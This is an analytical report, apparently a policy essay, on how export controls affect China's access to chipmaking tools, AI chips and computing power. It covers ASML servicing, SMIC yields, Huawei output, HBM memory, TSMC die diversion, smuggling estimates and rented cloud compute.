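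American rules also limit the support that "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, can give for foreign equipment at advanced Chinese plants. ASML lists these limits among its business risks, but it can send other staff instead. Most of the engineers it employs in China are Chinese and live there.

Dutch law leaves this gap because it controls exports, and an engineer who lives in Shanghai and repairs a machine there exports nothing. The EU regulation covers technical assistance, but mainly when it may contribute to weapons programmes or certain military uses. Japan's law likewise requires permission to export listed goods and to supply controlled technology, but this requirement is not a ban on repairs.

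Although there is no general bar on servicing, Dutch export rules do control some of what it requires. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export a replacement part made specially for a listed scanner. The same applies to software for using the scanner and to the technology required for its use, and EU law defines "use" to include maintenance and repair. The Dutch government could therefore make servicing very difficult by refusing licences for parts and software, without passing a law on servicing.

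It is not publicly known how far the Dutch government already restricts parts and servicing for ASML's machines in China. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government planned to limit ASML's ability to service them. Members of parliament asked Klever how many licences for parts were in force for machines in China, and how many would expire that year. She replied that the government does not comment on individual licences to particular destinations. ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing advanced Chinese plants in 2026, according to ChinaTalk, so the Dutch government has presumably allowed at least some parts to be exported.

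The Dutch government does not control the supply of every part a DUV scanner needs. The scanner's laser wears out, and ChinaTalk names two main suppliers, ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The United States can block Cymer's lasers, but to block Gigaphoton's it must either get Japan's help or claim jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. If only one of the three countries banned servicing, a factory could look for the same part in another.

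The Dutch may already have part of a legal basis for going further. Since April 2025 their regulation has also rested on the Strategic Services Act, although its list still covers equipment, software and technology, not repair work. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to make allies match American controls, would require licences for servicing, which officials would refuse by default. It could come to a vote in the second week of December, and the Dutch minister Sjoerdsma has gone to Washington to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

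### Germany, Taiwan and South Korea

Germany matters because a German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, supplies ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML's annual report names Zeiss as its only source of these parts and says ASML would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply them for a long period. Germany applies the EU list, which covers EUV machines, the best immersion machines and components specially designed for listed equipment. Zeiss would therefore need a German licence to sell EUV mirrors to a Chinese toolmaker.

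The ASML models only on the Dutch list may leave a gap. The Dutch requirement does not apply to transfers within the EU, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). A German chip factory that owns a 1980i could therefore sell it to a buyer in China without coming under the Dutch rule. Article 10 of the EU regulation lets German officials require a licence for an item on another member state's national list, but they have to know about the sale and notify the exporter.

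Taiwan bases its control list on the EU's. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese exporters need permission to supply them with controlled goods. In that respect Taiwan's system is closer to the American one than the Dutch and Japanese systems are.

South Korea licenses strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act and follows the multilateral lists, but it did not join the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan is on the American list of exempt countries, which suggests BIS did not consider their controls equivalent. This matters to ASML, which has manufacturing sites in both places.

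### Buying ahead of the deadlines

Governments usually announce export controls before they take effect, which gives customers time to stock up. The Dutch government told parliament about its plans for DUV machines in March 2023, published the regulation in June and brought it into force in September. ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect the newly controlled models from 2024. China accounted for 8% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third, according to the company's quarterly results.

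Stockpiling is only part of the explanation. ASML said at the time that it was filling old orders, because it had met less than half of Chinese demand in the previous two years. Other customers were also postponing deliveries, which freed machines for China. Many of those machines went to factories that made older kinds of chips and had less reason to fear the new rules.

Chinese buying continued through the next rounds of export rules. China took 49% of ASML's system sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024 and 47% in the third, when the Dutch added the 1970i and 1980i, before its share fell to 27% in the fourth. Its share was 41% for the whole of 2024 and 33% for 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML's annual report gives lower shares, 36.1% and 29.1%, because it includes servicing and other revenue. By the report's figures, Chinese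 customers paid ASML about €10.2 billion in 2024 and €9.5 billion in 2025.

The September 2024 extension took effect the day after publication, so it gave Chinese buyers almost no formal notice. They had other warnings, though, because the United States had restricted the same models at some factories eleven months earlier and the press had been reporting on the talks between the governments. The January 2025 extension gave two and a half months' notice.

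Japanese sales followed a different pattern. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about 39% between April and June 2023, just before the Japanese rules took effect, to about 50% a year later. It rose because Tokyo Electron could keep selling China the many machines not on the list. If Chinese companies had only been rushing to buy before the July deadline, the share should have fallen afterwards.

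IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. ASML had warned that its China sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). A fall after two strong years could mean that the controls are working or that customers already have most of the machines they wanted.

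## How much can China make for itself if tools and chips are withheld?

China already makes AI chips on the immersion machines it has bought from ASML, and it could continue for some time if no more arrived. It makes far fewer than Nvidia does, because a factory without EUV machines has to print the finest layers of a chip several times, and because China has very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own.

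### Printing one layer several times

In one exposure, an immersion machine can print lines as close as about 72 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The closest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any part). SMIC therefore prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two exposures can in principle produce lines 36 nanometres apart.

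Another method shifts more of the work to deposition and etching machines. The factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and then removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice turns each line into four walls. The walls need no second alignment, but the factory still needs extra exposures to cut them into separate wires.

In a 5-nanometre chip the closest wires are about 30 nanometres apart, too close to print with two exposures, so SMIC needs more exposures or more rounds of deposition and etching. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, so multi-patterning can work on a large scale. TSMC then adopted EUV for finer chips, but SMIC cannot do the same.

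Every exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If a chip needed 30 extra exposures and each had a 1% chance of ruining it, about 74% of the chips would survive. If the chance were 3%, only about 40% would.

Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, directly affects output. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best accelerator in 2025, combines two large dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on one wafer. At a 60% yield, a wafer provides enough good dies for 24 accelerators. At 20%, the low figure that the American Enterprise Institute gives for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, it provides enough for eight. Making a million accelerators a year would take about 3,500 wafers a month at the higher yield and 10,400 at the lower. A factory that also needs twice the scanner time for each wafer would use six times the scanner time for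 each good die if its yield were a third as high.

SMIC has made some progress beyond 7 nanometres. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a denser process, though one still less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Success with a phone processor doesn't guarantee success with an AI die, which is much larger and so more likely to contain a defect.

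### Huawei's output and the forecast

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, compares Huawei's plans with Nvidia's. It projects that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, in a deliberately generous case where Huawei makes twice as many chips as in McGuire's median case.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, generous case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
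|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | Under 3% to 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 2% to 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 1% to 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia also makes more chips and each new Nvidia generation is much more powerful than the last.

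A 5% share was probably too high an estimate for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The research company SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 of its 910C chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. These estimates suggest a share of between 1% and 3%. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, so 200,000 to 400,000 of them would be equivalent to 120,000 to 240,000 H100s.

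There is no full count for 2026 yet. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. McGuire's median case has 500,000 of them, plus 500,000 of the newer Ascend 950. Reports since then mostly show that Huawei cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) says the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply was falling short. Huawei and three other Chinese designers reportedly raised their prices by 20% to 50% that month. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that sales at Cambricon, one of the four, missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

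McGuire predicted a shortage, but we can't tell from a shortage whether Huawei made 600,000 chips or two million, since Chinese demand may exceed both. McGuire's forecast of chip quality already looks somewhat pessimistic about Huawei. It assumed that Huawei would have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Huawei has since brought the training version of that chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. It still has to deliver the chip on time and in quantity, and both depend partly on memory.

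### The shortage of memory

HBM is hard to make because a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 96% chance of being sound, about 72% of eight-layer stacks will work. If the chance is 84%, only about 25% will.

CXMT seems to be in roughly the second position. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts its yield for HBM3E, the type used with the H200, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. In testing, its product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it is likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E.

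CXMT expected in late October to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Chinese designers have already received samples. They have been buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price, so they may buy CXMT's memory even if it is expensive. CXMT can also afford some waste in making HBM, because a shortage of ordinary memory has sharply raised its profits (Wang, 2026, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*).

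*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, yet Huawei was shipping its own brand of it without naming a source. If an unidentified Chinese factory makes it, China is further along in making HBM than CXMT's yields suggest. If Huawei is repackaging foreign memory or using up old stock, its supply could run out.

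### Chips ordered from foreign foundries

Some of the chips counted as Chinese production were made in Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although American rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Those dies are enough for almost 1.5 million 910C chips, several times the number Huawei is thought to have finished in 2025.

The affair became public in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to a maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

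Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies makes it hard to judge how well SMIC can make its own. The Ascend 950 has less processing power than the older 910C. McGuire thinks this could mean that TSMC made most or even all of Huawei's earlier dies, and that SMIC is struggling to match them. If so, some of Huawei's output in 2025 came from a stock it cannot replenish.

BIS responded in January 2025 with its presumption against unapproved designers. Until November 2026, there were ways round it for less powerful chips. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) describes two of them in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The foundry could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Small designers without approval from Washington were the main users.

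A Chinese-owned front company in Southeast Asia could evade the limit by dividing a design similar to the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, into three parts, ordering each as a separate chip below the limit and having them joined later. The November rule closes both routes to designers that are based in China, Russia and other countries of concern or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It also closes them to designers with the same ties to the five countries that now need licences for AI chips, including Singapore and Malaysia. Unless the US government approves or authorises these designers, the foundry now needs a licence.

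TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders for chips of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that do not use HBM or advanced packaging. No company from mainland China is on the American list of approved designers. One person with direct knowledge said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, though the outlet could not verify how. Those designers will now have to compete with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC.

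A front company in Japan or Europe might still get through if it hid its Chinese owners well enough. TSMC now asks about parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, even for orders placed from Taiwan or the United States. Sophgo, however, was openly Chinese, and TSMC failed to discover who would use the chips. The new rule would have caught Sophgo's order where better ownership checks would not, because Sophgo would have needed approval or a licence whatever it said about its customer.

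### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC avoid much of its multi-patterning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype earlier that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei helped coordinate the work. The team took some parts from older ASML machines and had the most trouble with the mirrors, which ASML gets from Zeiss.

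ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time, since it knows that the method works and has people who have built such machines before. But after a prototype makes a good chip, China would still have to build many machines that can each process thousands of wafers a day. Even if the team meets the 2028 target, EUV is unlikely to add much to China's production of AI chips before the 2030s.

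### What a servicing ban would do

Until then, SMIC depends on ASML's immersion machines, and Dutch and Japanese companies may still service the tools in its advanced factories. Banning this servicing would affect machines China already has, which a ban on sales does not. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the tools would stop working within a year without servicing.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chip factories would suddenly stop if foreign toolmakers left. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit their field engineers in China, and the industry often uses local subcontractors. The factories could hire the same people at higher salaries, although some specialised repairs need engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

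Parts would be a bigger problem than labour. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser makes lasers that might replace those in ASML's scanners, and unauthorised suppliers copy many other parts from leaked designs. Factories could also stockpile parts during the 150 days that the MATCH Act would give allies to act before Washington imposed the controls itself. Once parts ran short, factories could strip some scanners to repair others.

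A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a collapse. Suppose China has 300 scanners and a shortage of parts disables a tenth of the remaining ones every three months. It would have about 197 working scanners after one year and 129 after two. These figures are invented, and nobody has published good data for estimating the real ones. But a scanner can also become useless for AI chips long before it stops working. If its alignment drifts by a nanometre or two, it may only be able to make older kinds of chips.

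ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although they may process fewer wafers an hour and their makers could not immediately replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. A ban on servicing imported machines of these types would cause a few difficult years and give Chinese toolmakers many new orders.

China makes no comparable replacement for ASML's scanners. Their failure could be the "death knell" for advanced chipmaking in China for some years, according to ChinaTalk. A ban on lithography tools alone would therefore do most of the damage of a wider ban, while giving less help to Chinese makers of other tools.

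The ban would also need to cover more than advanced plants. Otherwise, ASML could keep supplying parts to other Chinese factories that use the same scanners, and some of those parts could reach SMIC's best lines.

### Does denial speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia and ASML have both argued that withholding chips and tools pushes China to develop its own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. By October he put it at zero. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said in January 2023 that if China could not buy the machines it would develop them, even if that took time. Both companies want to sell to China, but their argument does not depend on their motives, because Chinese toolmakers and chip designers both need customers in order to improve.

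Chinese companies can gain share in their domestic AI chip market without making more chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, describes the two companies as set to dominate Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreats, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast of the domestic share. If Chinese companies and Nvidia each sell a million chips in China, the Chinese share is 50%. If Nvidia then leaves and Chinese sales stay the same, that share rises to 100%, but China gets half as many new chips as before.

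Beijing also caused part of Nvidia's decline by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. McGuire thinks this was probably a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Whatever the reason, American restrictions are therefore not the only pressure on China to become self-sufficient.

China began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls and would have done so without them. The Shanghai company SMEE has been trying to build lithography machines since 2002. In 2014 Beijing set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule.

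The controls seem to have made China try harder to supply itself. The third national fund, in May 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, as much as the first two combined. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Such a rule would have been very costly for SMIC when it could buy freely from Applied Materials and Lam Research. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) links the spread of advanced packaging in China to the difficulty of making finer chips without foreign tools.

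The evidence from output varies by product, and memory fits Nvidia's argument best. If SK Hynix could sell HBM freely in China, CXMT's would have few customers, because it is slower and more expensive, and most of what CXMT makes is scrapped. Chinese chip designers want it anyway because of the American ban, and CXMT can learn from producing it. But CXMT had begun developing HBM as early as 2024, possibly before the ban that December.

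Lithography fits the argument worst. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, longer than almost any other chipmaking tool, and it still has no working replacement. It could freely buy immersion machines until 2023, and SMEE failed to catch up in those years too. ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2025 that China would need many years to develop EUV. If he is right, ASML's warning is true only over a much longer period than most supporters of the controls are concerned with.

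The alternative is to sell China enough chips to draw customers away from Huawei. McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers would get that computing power immediately, while any harm to Huawei would take years to show. Beijing could also limit the harm by requiring state-backed companies to keep buying some of Huawei's Ascend chips. Selling chips on that scale might leave China with a weaker chip industry in the 2030s, but it would help Chinese AI companies in the years when Washington most wants to stay ahead of them.

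## How much computing power gets through, and does it defeat the purpose?

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they rely on publicly known cases and on dealers who advertise in China. Epoch AI used both to estimate in April 2026 that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips for China at the low end of that interval and the largest source at the high end.

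### Epoch AI's two routes

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale. Nearly every chip that arrives goes through both, so estimating the number of chips at either step should give roughly the same total.

Both estimates use a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval covers the middle 90%.

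The diversion estimate starts with the alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total by assuming that about 80% of what has been alleged is accurate, then raises it by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion has been discovered. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI used research on other offences, which suggests rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to find a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other contraband, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

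The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for sales of up to 40,000 a year during the H20 ban of April to July 2025. It then added chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, since it thinks dealers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips.

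The diversion simulation gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale simulation gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random results from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary result gives a high number.

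### How much depends on the detection rate

A simplified version of the diversion estimate takes 80% of the 282,000 H100e in alleged cases, or 225,600, and divides it by the share of diversion that has been uncovered. Epoch AI's main text puts that share between 10% and 80%, but one of its notes gives 60% as the upper end.

| Share of diversion detected | Calculation | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
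| 80% | 225,600 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |
| 25% | 225,600 ÷ 0.25 | 902,000 |
| 10% | 225,600 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |

The evidence about known cases is the same in every row, but the total varies eightfold.

Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion, 530,000, is well below the 902,000 in the middle row, mainly because it does not count the two largest cases in full. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Taking the midpoints lowers Supermicro's contribution from 141,000 H100e to about 106,000 and Megaspeed's from 111,000 to about 56,000. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to about 191,000, and applying the same two steps gives roughly 610,000. The remaining difference probably comes from how Epoch's simulation distributes values within each range, which a calculation using only midpoints can't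 reproduce.

Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Removing Megaspeed from the simplified calculation lowers the middle row to about 547,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two people, that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more chips than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, but some may be the same chips, so adding the two numbers could count them twice.

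### Why other estimates are lower

The first detailed estimate of chip smuggling covered only 2024. In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from roughly 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, the same two researchers had estimated an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled that year.

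Grunewald and Fist modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, and about 70 dealers in China each sell between 17 and 1,000 a month. In the other, between one and ten real cloud companies order 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and send on 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the first kind was happening on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both were. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations have since made the second kind look more likely, so their median estimate of smuggled chips may have been too low.

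ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e for the two years. Epoch AI compared these estimates with its own for each year. The last column below shows the average computing power per chip.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
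| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

Epoch AI assumes that more chips were smuggled in both years than CNAS does, and that the chips were better. It estimates that 83% of those smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were older A100s. It puts the H100 and H200 share in the CNAS estimate at 67%. For 2025, Epoch estimates that about half were Blackwell chips, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100.

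The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's, ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and all of them rely on the same few newspaper investigations. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, which raised it to 312,000.

Customs data provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. A smuggler has to mislead Malaysian customs but has less reason to mislead China's, because the trade is legal there. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 180,000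 H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Still, a gap this large on one route fits a total of several hundred thousand H100e better than a few tens of thousands.

Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure, writing in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would be around 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if all were B200s. Their figure may include most of a year's smuggling that Epoch AI's does not.

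Counts based only on documents are lower still. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and counted only the chips named in them. It said its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

### China's total supply

Smuggled chips are one of four sources of computing power for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power from each source, counting chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

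| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling would raise the total to about 3.05 million, well within the range. Chips physically in China would account for about two million of that.

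The legal imports are mostly chips that Nvidia weakened to meet American limits. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. Huawei's chips make up most of the domestic total. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100, based on its specifications, which makes the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs equivalent to 499,000 H100s. DeepSeek's researchers measured the chip at 60% of an H100, which would lower that total to about 390,000.

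An official Chinese figure offers some support for the estimate of how many chips are inside the country. A speech on the National Data Administration's website, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it counts sixteen-bit operations, or half as many if it counts eight-bit operations.

Rented computing power is the least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about nine million H100e. The lower limit comes from rentals that journalists have reported. The upper limit is the 20 million H100e that leading American designers had sold worldwide, minus chips owned by companies without cloud businesses, chips sold to China and chips used by American frontier developers. King thinks the true figure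 is probably near the lower limit, since no evidence suggests that Chinese companies rent most of the world's spare chips.

Long-distance delays seem unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using chips rented abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects they would. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another, inside the same data centre, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect the results. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

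The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from the number of chips China's AI services would need. It estimates that running models for users keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then divides by 20%, its guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any moment, and again gets 2.8 million.

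The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. ChinaTalk also appears to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, but if 20% is the share of all chips busy at a given moment, only the number of busy chips should be divided by it. Training keeps an average of about 34,000 H100e busy over a year, and adding the chips serving users brings the total to 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. The count of chips by source is therefore the better estimate, despite its gaps.

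### China's share of the world's computing power

By the end of 2025, AI chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total. Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of these were running, because new chips take around three months to install. ChinaTalk counts chips that China has acquired, whether or not they are running, so its figure should be compared with the 20 million.

According to King, the 20 million covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It includes chips later smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent, but not Chinese designs. Adding China's own 900,000 gives a world total of about 20.9 million. Chinese companies then had access to about 14% of the world's computing power, and 9% to 10% of the world total was inside China.

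Google alone held about five million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than four million. China's 2.8 million had to cover every Chinese AI developer as well as video recommendations, surveillance and every other use.

The 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China, and roughly match what xAI had at the time. They are about 3% of world sales, so by that measure Nvidia is fair to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

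China's share of the world's AI computing power has probably fallen during 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that pace held, the world total would be around 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and China would have needed to add about four million in 2026 to keep its 14%. Legal sales have contributed very little, since Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

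Smuggling and renting would then have to supply most of the four million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, forecast that Chinese companies would rent about one million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The report appeared in October, before BIS restricted such rentals.

### What the shortage has done to Chinese developers

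Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by Grunewald and Fist. Developers have an interest in complaining, because it might persuade Washington to allow more sales. But their choice of chips is consistent with the complaint. They pay a large premium for smuggled chips, and only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

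The shortage is worst for the best chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated that by mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one China could import legally. Smuggled chips therefore matter more for training than for other work. In the same paper, they estimated that smuggled chips made up perhaps 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, compared with 6% of its capacity for running models.

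China also has trouble concentrating its chips in one place, which a large training run requires. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

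The best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. That gap is much smaller than the one in computing power, and critics see it as evidence that the controls do not work.

Efficiency is part of the explanation. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, far fewer than American companies were using for their largest models. Grunewald and Fist argue that V3 shows little about whether the controls work, because DeepSeek used legally bought H800s that were only 10% to 30% less capable than the unrestricted version. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers can use them on many more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a Chinese company reach a given level of capability, but it does little to close the gap with American companies unless the Chinese company can keep its methods secret.

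Copying American models by training on their answers also takes much less computing power, which is another reason the gap in models can be smaller than the gap in chips.

Some of the strongest Chinese models may also owe their success to the chips that the controls were meant to withhold. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those traces could come from smuggled chips or lawfully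 rented ones, but either way these models are poor evidence that China can do without American hardware.

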